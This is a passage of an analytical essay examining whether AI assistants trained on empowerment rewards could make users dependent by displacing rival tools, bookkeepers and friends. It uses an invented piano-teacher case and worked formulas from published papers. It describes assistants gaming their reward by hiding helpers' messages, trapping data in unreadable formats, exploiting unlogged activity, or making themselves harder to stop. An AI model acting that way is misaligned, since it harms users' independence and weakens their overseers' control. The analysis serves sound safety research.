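# AI assistants that become indispensable by displacing other tools, providers and human helpers

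## What an empowerment reward is and what it means to be indispensable

An empowerment reward is a training signal that rewards an AI assistant according to how much its user is able to do, regardless of the user's particular goals. Researchers have proposed such rewards as a way to build helpful machines that need not guess what people want. One worry is that an assistant could score well by becoming its user's only remaining means of getting things done. Rival products, older tools and human helpers would drop away, and although the user would do more than before, they could do very little if the assistant stopped. No experiment appears to have shown an assistant trained this way driving out the alternatives, so the worry rests on theory and on evidence from neighbouring settings.

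In an invented case, a self-employed piano teacher with thirty pupils lets an assistant reschedule lessons in her calendar. It does this well enough that after a month she stops keeping her paper diary. The assistant then starts sending her invoices, so her bookkeeper, who used to come in every quarter, now does only her yearly tax return and gives the freed days to other clients. When a parent disputes a bill, she asks the assistant, which answers even at eleven at night, instead of ringing a friend who has taught for longer. After a year she has more pupils and tidier accounts, but she can no longer keep track of her own timetable, the bookkeeper is fully booked, and she rarely speaks to her friend except at Christmas.

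A control channel is a route by which a person gets things done. The teacher's diary, her bookkeeper, her friend and her own grasp of her timetable are all control channels, and so is the assistant. Displacement is a fall in the use or availability of the other channels as the assistant takes over their work, whether or not the change is good for her.

### Empowerment in bits

The measure comes from work on animals and robots. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted one utility function that would serve a bacterium, a chimpanzee and a person alike. Sugar, social rank and money, they noticed, all leave their owner with more options. Counting the available actions would not capture this, because several actions can lead to the same result and one action can lead to several. So they borrowed from information theory and treated acting as a kind of signalling. The agent's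 actions are the message sent, the world is a noisy line, and what the agent later senses is the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of that line:

E = max I(Aⁿ ; Sₜ₊ₙ), with the maximum over all distributions p(aⁿ)

Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, and Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent senses n steps later. Work on assistants usually uses the state of the world instead of what the agent senses. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the result.

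Suppose the teacher can keep a Tuesday lesson or cancel it. If each choice reliably has its own result, her empowerment over that lesson is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the lesson goes ahead whatever she does, her empowerment is 0. If the booking system follows her choice nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise, it is about 0.53 bits. When her choices work reliably, adding a third action, ringing the pupil herself to cancel, leaves her empowerment at 1 bit, because actions with the same effect count as one. Whether two effects count as the same depends on what one records. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right if one records the feel of the hand, but not if one records only the page.

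The maximum in the formula is a measuring device and no prediction of conduct. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, point out, the distribution of actions that achieves the capacity is different from the one that governs how an empowerment-driven agent behaves. This makes the quantity awkward for training, since a designer has data only on what people do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore dropped the maximum and measured the information in the person's actions as the person actually chooses them. They call the result effective empowerment:

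E(π_H, π_R) = 𝔼[ Σ γᵗ I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

Here π_H and π_R are the human's and the assistant's ways of choosing actions, aₜ is the human's action at time t, and s⁺ is a state a random number of steps later. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later steps. The sum covers all time steps, so the assistant earns reward for steering toward situations where the person's actions will matter later as well as now.

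The two measures differ on options that nobody uses. If the teacher keeps the lesson nine weeks in ten, her choice carries about 0.47 bits a week, although the channel could carry 1. If she never cancels, her choice carries no information, so taking away her ability to cancel would cut her empowerment from 1 bit to 0 but leave her effective empowerment at 0. An unused route to somewhere new therefore has value under the original definition but not under the version built for training. In this simple setting, a duplicate route has no value under either.

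### Why researchers want assistants to raise it

Assistants are usually built to infer what a person wants and help with that. Inference fails when the person acts erratically or when the true goal is missing from the list of candidates. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed skipping inference and adding the human's estimated empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to whatever general reward the assistant already had. Salge and Polani had suggested measuring a human's empowerment in 2017, as part of a substitute for Asimov's laws of robotics. Du and colleagues described theirs as the first method to work with real users.

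The simplest test put a simulated person in a grid, hemmed in by four heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. When the assistant inferred the goal from a short, correct list of possibilities, the person always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. When the list included every square, success fell to 50 per cent, often because the assistant had put a block on the square the person was trying to reach. The empowerment assistant, which didn't know the goal, succeeded every time but took an average of 4.8 steps.

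They then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags, with a learned copilot adjusting the controls. To save computation, they approximated the copilot's empowerment bonus with the spread of final positions across ten random simulated continuations. Players landed 33 per cent of the time with the bonus and 17 per cent without it. Their comments suggest that the copilot with the bonus made the craft more stable but gave them less control of the side thrusters, and that most of them could make use of this. When the researchers set the weight on empowerment too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which kept more positions within reach than landing would.

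Myers and colleagues made the idea workable in larger environments by learning compact representations of which future states tend to follow which actions. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, their assistant played with simulated humans and beat the earlier empowerment method in all three kitchens tested. In the cramped kitchen, it scored 91, against 39 for an assistant that inferred rewards. Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the average reward the person obtains. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over every possible state of the world, which real goals are not. It also covers only the reward a person obtains while acting alongside the assistant, not what the person could do after the assistant was gone.

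A construction by Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, shows how far the first assumption can mislead. A person has four possible goals and three time steps. One assistant makes all four goals reachable. The other blocks them all and gives the person a board of seven switches that affect nothing they care about. With the board, the person has eight choices at each step (seven switches, or leaving them alone), so empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. With real help it is 3.70 bits, so an assistant that maximises capacity would provide the board. Effective empowerment would avoid this problem, since a person intent on a goal has no reason to play with the switches, but it doesn't measure whether the person achieves that goal. In another example, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues swap the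 outcomes of two goals, so that pursuing either one delivers the other. The interaction carries 0.9 bits about the person's goal both before and after the swap, but the person goes from succeeding nine times in ten to never succeeding. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer to base guarantees on a measure by Heitzig and Potham of how attainable a person's possible goals are.

Jacob Cannell's 2022 post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes the most ambitious case for empowerment, with machines at or beyond human ability in mind. Cannell argues that more health, wealth, knowledge and influence will help people achieve whatever they ultimately want, and that good plans for different ends become more alike the further ahead one plans. Human values are complicated and will drift, so a machine that locks in a slightly wrong model of them could do lasting damage, a model it would not need if it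 worked to increase people's power to shape the future. Cannell also argues that any capable AI will need some way to estimate its own power, so making a selfish machine altruistic may only require changing whose power it estimates.

Readers objected in the comments that people want more than options. Charlie Steiner argued that such a machine would have people accumulate resources and never spend them, a larger version of the hovering lander problem. Another commenter said that people want fun, and want not to suffer, as ends in themselves, and asked how the formula would distinguish a machine that gathers resources for someone from one that makes that person hungrier for power. Cannell granted that long horizons favour saving over spending, and proposed using learned human values for the short term. He also replied that a machine more capable than its owner would do better to produce the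 wealth itself than to reshape the owner.

That last answer rules out one danger by describing another. A machine that produces wealth itself doesn't need an owner who can produce it, and the piano teacher is now in roughly that owner's position. The objection about ends also applies to her. Her friend gave her advice and was therefore a control channel, but that wasn't why she kept up the friendship. An empowerment score can count the advice but no other part of the friendship.

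Du and colleagues hoped for the opposite result. They expected a reward for the human's own control to favour a robot that clears a blocked hallway over one that carries the person down it, and they present the reward as a safeguard against an overly helpful assistant that constricts its user. That expectation is reasonable where the person must do the steering, as in the lander, but weaker where the person's action is a request. When the teacher asks an assistant to file the accounts, her request is an action that reliably gets them filed, so it counts toward her score whether or not she or anyone else could still file them. The same is true in their own example of a person facing four doors, where opening the fourth adds nothing to the person's empowerment because it leads to the same place as the third.

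### Dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the standard explanation of the dependence that the teacher has acquired along with her tidier accounts. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he argued that power belongs to a relation and never to a person alone. One party depends more on another when it has invested more in goals that the other mediates, and less when those goals are more available elsewhere. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. Emerson left how the two factors combine as an empirical question, so his theory predicts whether dependence will rise or fall as each factor changes, but not by how much.

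An alternative is less available when switching to it is expensive or difficult. A bookkeeper who would take the teacher back at three times the old fee is only partly available, and so is any option with a high switching cost, meaning the money, time, data and habit that a person gives up in moving. Power in this sense is also a potential, visible only when one side makes a demand that the other would rather refuse, so a provider can hold a great deal of power over its users for years without any sign of it. Emerson wrote about people and groups, and his scheme here most naturally fits the company that runs the assistant, which has many customers and hardly depends on any one of them.

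Emerson thought such imbalances were unstable. In his example, all the local house builders rely on a single loan agency, so they will be ready to welcome a second lender. The weaker party tends to look for alternatives or to care less about what the stronger party provides. This counts against the worry, because an assistant that made itself the only option would also make its users want a rival. But Emerson also describes an adjustment that leaves the imbalance in place, in which people change their values so that meeting the stronger party's demands hurts less. A teacher who decides that she never liked doing accounts, for example, feels more comfortable about relying on the assistant but still depends on it just as much.

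A person's dependence on an assistant is what they would lose if it were withdrawn, given the alternatives that remain. Measuring it means comparing the person's power with and without the assistant. Suppose, with made-up figures, that before the assistant came the teacher could reliably bring about eight distinguishable outcomes in her working week, which is 3 bits, and that with it she can bring about thirty-two, or 5 bits. If she could still manage the original eight on her own, withdrawing the assistant would take away 2 bits. If she could now manage only two, or 1 bit, it would take away 4. A reward computed while the assistant is running, with no allowance for its stopping, is 5 bits in both cases.

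### Better, neglected or pushed out

A record of the teacher's activity would have the same shape under three quite different explanations: the assistant's share rises and everything else falls.

The assistant may simply be better. The teacher still has the diary and the bookkeeper still has free days, so the teacher could return to either tomorrow but prefers the assistant. Such displacement does little harm, and it is how useful inventions ordinarily spread.

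Or the alternatives may have decayed because she stopped using them, without the assistant doing anything beyond its job. The bookkeeper filled the empty days, and the teacher's memory for her timetable faded.

The assistant may also have made the alternatives harder to use. It might have moved the accounts into a format that the bookkeeper's software cannot open, or let the friend's messages sink to the bottom of a daily summary. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour tended to come before a higher reward, so a habit like this could develop without any plan.

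A withdrawal test, which takes the assistant away for a time, shows whether the alternatives still work. It can therefore distinguish an assistant that is merely better than the alternatives from one whose alternatives have been lost through neglect or removal. It can't distinguish neglect from removal, because the bookkeeper is unavailable in both cases. That requires examining what the assistant did and comparing it with what a similar assistant trained without the reward does. Some cases will be borderline, such as an assistant that could easily have kept a copy of the accounts in a common format but didn't. It has removed nothing, yet it has left the teacher in a worse position than necessary.

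The suspected failure is the case in which the reward itself produces removal, or at least a preference for letting things decay. It needs each of these steps to hold:

1. The designers reward the assistant for the person's empowerment as measured while the assistant is working.
2. The measure gives little or no credit for a second route to something the person can already get through the assistant.
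3. Some actions open to the assistant raise the score and weaken other control channels at the same time.
4. Training finds those actions and strengthens them, in preference to ways of helping that leave the other channels alone.
5. The person moves over to the assistant, and the neglected tools, helpers and skills become hard to recover.
6. The person's power without the assistant falls below where it began, even as power with it rises.

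The arithmetic of the cancelled lesson already gives a simple version of step 2, but it shows only that removing a duplicate can leave the reward unchanged. An assistant would need some further reason to remove one. Whether such a reason exists, and whether an assistant would learn it in training, is conjecture until someone builds the model or runs the experiment. Steps 5 and 6 can happen without an empowerment reward, so finding them among users of ordinary assistants would make the outcome more believable but wouldn't show that the reward causes it.

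## When the reward favours removing a person's other options

Under the original definition of empowerment, taking an option away from someone can never raise their score. The score is a capacity, meaning the most information that any way of choosing among the available actions could carry. Every way of choosing that remains after an action is removed was already possible, because the person could have chosen never to take that action. The maximum now covers a smaller set, so it either stays the same or falls. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that people's actual behaviour can't carry more information than the capacity, since that behaviour is one of the ways of choosing in the set.

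An assistant rewarded for capacity would therefore gain nothing by hiding the bookkeeper's messages from the piano teacher. If hiding them took effort that could have gone into something useful, the assistant would have a reason not to. The argument assumes that the remaining actions work exactly as they did before. An assistant that replaces the paper diary with a better calendar can raise capacity, but the gain comes entirely from the calendar.

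The board of useless switches looks like a counterexample only because the assistant has just two settings. One opens the goals and freezes the switches, and the other does the reverse. The assistant with the higher capacity score used the second, which blocked all four of the person's goals. If a third setting left both open, and the interaction still ended once the person reached a goal, the person could produce 804 distinguishable histories over three steps, against 512 with the switches alone. Capacity would be 9.65 bits instead of 9, so the assistant would leave the goals open.

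So displacing a person's other options increases the assistant's reward only when another condition also holds. The displacement could change how the person chooses or relieve someone with limited attention, the reward could subtract what the person could do alone, or the record could omit some of the help they get.

### An unreliable helper

Effective empowerment can rise when an option disappears, because it depends on how the person really chooses. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda that calls this quantity "on-policy empowerment", splits it into two terms:

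I(A ; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when many different things happen. The second, which is subtracted, is large when the result remains uncertain even after we know which action the person took. An action with unpredictable results can therefore take more from the score than it adds.

In an invented example, the teacher has a lesson each week that she is unsure whether to hold. She keeps it, cancels it, or asks her friend and follows the advice, each equally often, and the friend says "keep" as often as "cancel". The lesson goes ahead half the time, so the first term is 1 bit. She asks her friend one week in three, and that action leaves the outcome at even odds, so the second term is 1/3 of a bit and her effective empowerment is 2/3 of a bit. If the friend becomes unreachable and she splits her choices evenly between keeping and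 cancelling, her effective empowerment rises to 1 bit. Her capacity is 1 bit in both cases, because the most informative way of choosing never involves asking the friend.

The same thing can happen with a friend who adds a new outcome, which the friend in this example does not. Suppose that half the time the friend offers to teach the lesson instead, and otherwise says "keep" or "cancel" with equal chance. The friend is then the teacher's only route to a third outcome. Losing the friend lowers her capacity from 1.09 bits to 1 but raises her effective empowerment from 0.98 to 1. An assistant rewarded for effective empowerment would therefore get slightly more reward by letting the friendship lapse.

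The formula treats the friend's judgement as noise. Yet the teacher asks because the friend may have a good reason to say "cancel", such as having heard from the pupil's mother that the child was exhausted. If the recorded state of the world included such reasons, the advice would be more predictable and the penalty would shrink, though it might not vanish. In a week when the friend is certain to say "keep", two of the teacher's three equally likely actions lead to the same result, and the score is 0.92 bits, still below the 1 bit she would have without the friend. So even a perfectly reliable duplicate can lower the score when the person chooses among routes. This would not happen if the person first decided on a result and then picked a route to it.

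The figures also depend on what the teacher does after the friend is gone. If she loses confidence and keeps every doubtful lesson, her actions carry no information and the score drops to 0. An assistant would gain from removing a user's other options only if the user kept making varied decisions afterwards.

The possible gain is also limited. For a single decision, effective empowerment cannot exceed capacity, and removing options cannot raise capacity, so removal alone can add at most the initial difference between the two. For another purpose, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated people who always took the action most likely to achieve their goal, in 50,000 random one-step situations with eight actions and five possible outcomes. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits, and the people's actions carried an average of 0.497 bits. In these simulations, removing options could therefore have gained at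 most 0.088 bits on average, about 15 per cent of capacity. The limit could be higher for people who choose less well.

An assistant might also score higher by making the helper more reliable than by removing them. If the friend always taught the lesson when asked, the teacher would have three reliable outcomes and a score of 1.58 bits. Training would favour removing the friend only where that was easier, which it may well be. An assistant that handles someone's messages can hide a friend's replies but can't make the friend more reliable.

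### Too many options to choose among

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) replace the information-theoretic measure of empowerment with one that includes a limit on how many options a person can handle. They build it in two steps from the goals a person might have.

The first step gives each possible goal g a capability C(s, g), which runs from 0 to 1. It equals 1 if the goal holds in the present state s, and 0 if the game ends without the goal being reached. Otherwise it equals the capability expected one time step later, multiplied by a discount γ slightly below 1. In effect, C is the probability that the person would attain the goal if they tried, reduced for delay. The calculation uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes.

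The second step combines the capabilities into individual power, in bits:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, with the sum over all possible goals g

A person who can reliably attain any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ must exceed 1, which makes reliable options count for more than doubtful ones. Heitzig and Potham (2025) illustrate this in an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. With ζ = 2, the certain outcomes give 2 × 1² = 2, or 1 bit. The coin tosses have four possible outcomes, each with probability ½, and give 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits.

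This form follows from a short list of requirements, including that the labels on the goals must not matter, unreachable goals must add nothing, and the power from two unconnected parts of life must add up. Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 because it makes the measure symmetric. Someone who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs has log₂ k bits of power, while someone who faces k equally likely outcomes whatever they do has (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits, which equals −log₂ k when ζ = 2.

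They then ask how many options an assistant should offer. Each option on the menu attains a different goal, and the person picks with a probability proportional to e^β if the option is the one they want and to 1 if it isn't. The number β says how well the person chooses: at 0 they pick at random, and as it grows they stop making mistakes. With k options, the chance of picking the right one is

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

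All k goals have the same capability, so the sum is k times C^ζ and

I(k) = log₂ k + ζ log₂ e^β − ζ log₂(e^β + k − 1)

A longer menu raises the first term, because there are more goals, and lowers the total through the last, because each goal becomes harder to hit. The two effects balance where 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), which gives

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

For β = 2 and ζ = 2 this is 6.4, so six options is best. Working the formula through for other lengths gives:

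| Options on the menu | Chance of getting the one wanted | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 12 | 40% | 0.95 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |
| 36 | 17% | 0.13 bits |

An assistant rewarded for capacity would offer all thirty-six options, as Heitzig and Potham point out, while one rewarded for individual power would cut the list to six. Shortening the list can be good service. A person who wants a plumber on a Sunday doesn't want every plumber in the county, and good human secretaries routinely shorten lists.

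The same arithmetic can justify removing someone's alternatives. The best number of options is very sensitive to β, which the assistant's designers must estimate. With ζ still at 2, it is about two for β = 1 and nineteen for β = 3, so an assistant that underestimates its user's β will remove far too many. The labels on the goals don't affect the result, so six options that all go through the assistant score as well as six that include the bookkeeper and the friend, if the person is equally likely to succeed with each.

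In their model every option leads to a different outcome, whereas displacement often removes a second route to the same outcome. An invented extension covers that case. The teacher, with β = 2, wants either to keep a lesson or to cancel it. With one route to each, she gets what she wants 88 per cent of the time and has 0.63 bits of power. If she gains a second way to keep the lesson, she succeeds 94 per cent of the time when she wants to keep it but only 79 per cent when she wants to cancel it, because there is one more wrong option she could choose. Her power falls to 0.58 bits. Removing the spare route would restore the 0.05 bits, so a duplicate slightly reduces her power here, which it does not do under capacity. If both goals had a spare route, the effects would cancel out.

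Limited attention is a reason to delete options mainly when the assistant can't sort or explain them instead. Suppose it sorts twenty options into five folders of four, and the teacher picks a folder with the same skill, judging each folder by her chance of success inside it. On the same assumptions, her power is 1.39 bits, more than with either the plain list of twenty or the best short list, so long as opening a folder takes her little time. Helping her choose better would increase her power more. With β = 3, she would have 2.40 bits even with the unsorted list of twenty. Heitzig and Potham note that where people's skill at choosing varies with the situation, their robot would have a reason to steer toward situations in which people choose well.

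An option left off a short menu is also not lost at once. The bookkeeper whom the assistant leaves off today's list is still in business tomorrow, and the teacher can ask for the full list. But the option can be lost over time, because an option that nobody sees gets little use, and a helper without work finds other work. A simulation in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) has this kind of feedback, though with a different objective. An AI agent recommends the action it expects a person to value most. It knows the person's values exactly and never lies, and each recommendation is only a small nudge. But each nudge also raises the value of the recommended action, so the agent recommends it more and more, until the other options are gone. This outcome depends largely on the assumption that recommending an action makes it more valued. The paper proposes penalising choices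 that lower a person's future agency. That penalty would need a measure that counts the shrinking menu as a loss. For a person with β = 2, individual power would count it as a gain until only six options were left.

Heitzig and Potham's full objective gives human helpers some protection, because it adds up the power of everyone affected and gives most weight to those who have least. At a moderate setting of that weight, lowering one person's power from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain to one other person who also started at 1 bit. Ruining the bookkeeper to please the teacher would therefore lower the robot's score. But a bookkeeper who leaves for better clients loses no power, and the teacher still loses the bookkeeper's help. For dependence on the system itself, Heitzig and Potham suggest a separate adjustment that makes the robot plan for the chance of its own failure.

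### A reward for the gap

A company might reasonably want to reward an assistant only for what it adds. If the teacher would have kept her timetable in order anyway, the assistant deserves no credit for that. The obvious formula subtracts one figure from the other:

reward = power with the assistant − power without it

Suppose, with invented figures, that she has 4 bits of power with the assistant and would have 3 without it. The reward is the difference, 1. If the assistant then lets her other options deteriorate until she would have only 1 bit without it, the reward rises to 3, though she can do nothing that she couldn't do before. The reward can rise even if the assistant serves her worse. If its neglect of the alternatives also reduced her power with the assistant by half a bit, she would have 3.5 bits with it and 1 without. Both figures are lower than at the start, yet the reward would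 still be 2.5, up from 1.

Rewarding the gap between the two figures is the most direct incentive for displacement, because that gap measures her dependence.

A baseline that the assistant can't affect removes the problem. The designers measure what the teacher can do alone before the assistant arrives, find 3 bits, and subtract 3 from then on. The reward is now 1 whether her other options improve or get worse. Subtracting a constant never changes which of two courses of action scores higher, so the assistant is again rewarded for her power with it. It no longer has this particular reason to weaken her other options, but it has no reason to protect them either.

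The baseline has to stay fixed, however, because if the company measures it afresh each January and training rewards the assistant over several years, eroding the teacher's alternatives in the first year raises the assistant's reward in the second. But if the company never updates the baseline, it becomes outdated. The teacher might have learned to do her own accounts, or her bookkeeper might have retired for unrelated reasons. Comparing her with similar teachers who have no assistant would keep the baseline current and mostly beyond the assistant's influence. This comparison would fail if assistants became so common that local bookkeepers closed, because the teachers in the comparison group would have lost their alternatives too.

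In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2026) study an assistant that serves one person while a bystander shares the same space. To measure how much the assistant disempowers the bystander, they calculate the bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant and with a reference assistant that acts at random, then take the difference. Both calculations begin from the same starting conditions, so nothing the trained assistant does can lower the reference figure. They use the difference only as a measurement after training, never as a reward.

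### Help that the record misses

An assistant's reward has to come from data, and the data cover only part of a person's life. When the teacher sends a request through the assistant, a log records what she asked for and what happened, but there is no log when she calls over the fence to a neighbour.

An invented example shows how this can lower the score. Each week the teacher keeps or cancels a lesson, with equal chance. Half the time she passes her decision on through her neighbour, who always gets it right. The rest of the time she uses the assistant, which follows her decision nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise. Her choices carry 0.77 bits a week about whether the lesson happens. But in the neighbour's weeks the log records that she asked for nothing, so whether the lesson takes place looks like chance. Her effective empowerment, calculated from the log, is only 0.27 bits.

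If the neighbour drops out and she sends everything through the assistant, the logged figure doubles to 0.53 bits, while her real figure falls from 0.77 to the same 0.53. The assistant's score rises even though it is worse than the neighbour and its user is worse off. This is the only reason for displacement that doesn't require a noisy helper, an overloaded user or an odd choice of reward, since the designers may have intended to measure everything.

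They could leave out the weeks in which the assistant received no request. Each remaining week scores 0.53 bits with or without the neighbour, so if the reward is the average over those weeks, the incentive to remove the neighbour disappears. But effective empowerment is a sum over time, so doubling the number of logged weeks would double the reward, and the assistant would earn more by handling more of the teacher's business. A safer fix is to find out what the teacher decided regardless of how she passed it on, for instance by asking her.

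Designers of these methods know that observation is a weak point. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* lists as a limitation its assumption that the assistant can see the human's actions, which may be hard to observe in practice. It also warns that an agent might exploit the reward by restricting the information in its own observations, if it is able to. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026), which is about agents that explore for themselves rather than assistants, compares its method with several that estimate empowerment from the actions recorded in a stored dataset. Such estimates cannot draw on actions that nobody recorded. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a way to estimate from interaction logs how far people's goals are still reflected in what happens, but they recommend it only for monitoring, arguing that rewarding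 a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement.

### What published systems use

Effective empowerment, which penalises unpredictable helpers, has been used as a training reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trained assistants on it by trial and error, and Yang and colleagues gave it to their assistant at every time step. The simulated user had no second helper in either case, so the reward could not favour removing one. Du and colleagues used the spread of final results as a substitute, which is less likely to favour removing a helper because it does not penalise unpredictability. Losing the friend who only says "keep" or "cancel" would leave that spread unchanged, and losing the friend who sometimes teaches the lesson would narrow it.

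The case for short menus comes from an objective that Heitzig and Potham have published in full but so far analysed only in small theoretical models, leaving tests at scale for later. Their result concerns how many options to show. It is conjecture that an assistant would also let the hidden options disappear. A reward for the gap is hypothetical, because none of these assistants is trained on one.

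The programming assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) already relies on a narrow record. It is built on the idea of empowerment, and its formal description of the state of the world contains only the text of the program. A colleague who explains a bug appears in that description only through what the programmer then types, and if the colleague left the company, the description would not include the change. The training method gives the assistant little opportunity to exploit this. A language model finds easily predicted stretches in programs that people have already written, and the assistant learns to write the longest such stretch and then stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer. Because it learns by copying existing text, it never tests whether drawing the programmer away from colleagues would raise its score. An assistant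 trained by trial and error on the same narrow record, over months of work with the same person, would have the opportunity to do so.

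## Shutdown, breakdown and the value of keeping alternatives

A spare tool is most useful when the main one stops working. If an assistant's reward assumes that the assistant will always be available, that situation has probability zero, so a tool that is useful only then adds nothing to the reward. The piano teacher's paper diary therefore counts for nothing, even if it would save her week in an outage. Discounting the future doesn't fix this, because it reduces the value of later weeks but still assumes that she will have the assistant in all of them.

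### Sixteen outcomes or twenty

Suppose the teacher can reliably bring about any of 16 outcomes in her working week with the assistant, and any of 8 without it. The assistant then moves her accounts and timetable into its own format, which lets it do more for her, so she can now bring about 20 outcomes with its help. But her bookkeeper can't open the files and her diary is out of date, so without the assistant only one outcome is possible, whatever she does.

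| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives kept | 16 outcomes (4 bits) | 8 outcomes (3 bits) |
| Alternatives gone | 20 outcomes (4.32 bits) | 1 outcome (0 bits) |

The rise from 16 to 20 is an assumed benefit of the new format, which also removes the alternatives. Without that benefit, an assistant that never failed would be indifferent between the two rows, and one with any chance of failing would prefer to keep the alternatives.

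With the gain, an assistant that never fails should displace them, since only the middle column counts. Now let f be the chance that it is out of action in a given period. The teacher's expected power in bits is

kept: 4(1 − f) + 3f = 4 − f

gone: 4.32(1 − f) + 0f = 4.32 − 4.32f

These are equal when f = 0.32/3.32, or about 9.6 per cent. Below that, displacement is better, because the small gains on most days add up to more than the large losses on a few.

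Heitzig and Potham add up power in a way that gives bad outcomes more weight. Their formula has three exponents, which set its aversion to inequality between people, to unevenness over time and to uncertainty. With all three set to 1, one person and one period, it reduces to

score = −log₂ 𝔼[2^(−I)]

where I is the person's power in bits. For someone with a certain number of reliable outcomes, 2^(−I) is 1 divided by that number, so the assistant should keep the expected value of this fraction low:

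kept: (1 − f)/16 + f/8 = 0.0625 + 0.0625f

gone: (1 − f)/20 + f/1 = 0.05 + 0.95f

The two are now equal at f = 0.0125/0.8875, or about 1.4 per cent. If f is the share of the year in which the assistant doesn't work, displacement scores higher with up to 35 days of outage under expected bits, but with only up to about 5 days under the risk-averse score. Doubling any one of the exponents lowers the limit to about 0.14 per cent. No exponent lowers it to zero, however, so an assistant that treats its own failure as impossible will displace the alternatives under every one of these scores.

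### Planning for a breakdown

Heitzig and Potham propose making the robot plan as if it might fail. Designers would add to the robot's model of the world a per-step rate δ at which the robot becomes defunct, temporarily or permanently, and does nothing. They ask for a rate above 1 − γ, where γ is the robot's discount factor, so with γ = 0.99 the rate would be more than 1 per cent. In 2025, they wrote that this "will prevent" policies that make people depend too much on the robot's presence, but in the 2026 version they changed the wording to "should prevent".

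Whether it does so in the example depends on how long a breakdown lasts. If it is permanent, the share of the discounted future that the teacher spends without the assistant is

γδ/(1 − γ + γδ)

which is about one half when δ = 1 − γ. That is far above both limits, so the assistant keeps the alternatives. If every breakdown lasts a single step, a rate of 1.1 per cent leaves her without the assistant only 1.1 per cent of the time. This meets the proposed minimum but is below even the risk-averse limit, so the assistant displaces them anyway.

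The designers therefore need to know how long failures last as well as how often they happen. They also need a model of what the teacher could do in the meantime, including whether the bookkeeper would have a free day and how quickly the teacher could relearn her own timetable. Usage logs contain little of this information because they cover the weeks when the assistant was working.

A high rate can also make the assistant too cautious. Under the risk-averse score, once f exceeds one in fifteen, no improvement in the assistant can make up for losing the alternatives, even if the teacher could do a million things with it. An assistant that expects to be absent for half the future would turn down integrations that most people would accept. Companies do withdraw products, but few users would plan as if they had an even chance of losing the assistant.

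A failure that disables a system can also disable its backup. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving a powerful AI the primary goal of being shut down. The AI would work inside a weak barrier with a shutdown button just beyond it, so that any dangerous ability would also let it reach the button. Conitzer worries that people might come to depend on a system that fails to reach the button for years and then succeeds. They could perhaps go back to an earlier, slightly weaker system, but if the breakthrough came from a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, the earlier system might now be able to shut itself down too. Two calendars on the same company's servers are a more ordinary version of the problem, and a planning model that treated them as independent would wrongly count the second as a backup for the teacher.

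The added failure rate in the proposal is fixed, so the assistant can't improve its score by lowering it. If designers instead let the assistant estimate its risk of stopping and act on the estimate, it could protect the teacher's power either by preserving her alternatives or by making itself harder to stop.

### Planning for an assistant that turns hostile

Heitzig and Potham's second hedge guards against an assistant that keeps running but works against people. The planning model includes a small rate at which the robot becomes permanently corrupt and starts trying to minimise human power. A healthy robot that plans for this should avoid giving its later self too much control.

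A hostile assistant is a stricter test of an alternative than a breakdown. Suppose the assistant finds the teacher a new bookkeeper and handles all their messages. If the assistant merely stops working, the teacher and the bookkeeper can phone each other. A hostile assistant could have cancelled the bookkeeper's contract beforehand, so a bookkeeper the teacher deals with only through the assistant offers much less protection against it. The planning model has to represent what a hostile assistant could do with each permission it holds, which is harder than representing one that does nothing. The hedge gives no protection against attacks the model omits.

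The 2026 version also appears to contain an arithmetic error. It reverses the sign of the power score while the robot is corrupt, then reverses the sign of the long-run total when a healthy robot looks ahead to that state. In the 2025 version the total was a plain discounted sum, so the two reversals cancelled as intended. In the 2026 version it is a logarithm, so they no longer cancel. In a recalculation with exponents of 1, a healthy future in which the teacher always has X outcomes contributes 1/((1 − γ)X) to the quantity the robot tries to keep low, while a corrupt future with the same X outcomes contributes (1 − γ)/X. With γ = 0.99, the corrupt future therefore counts for one ten-thousandth as much, and the hedge has almost no effect. Reversing the sign of the sum before taking the logarithm would restore it.

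### A constraint on long-run power

Heitzig and Potham also suggest using human power as a limit on what an assistant may do while it pursues some other task. In one version, an action is permissible only if it doesn't lower aggregate human power in the long run:

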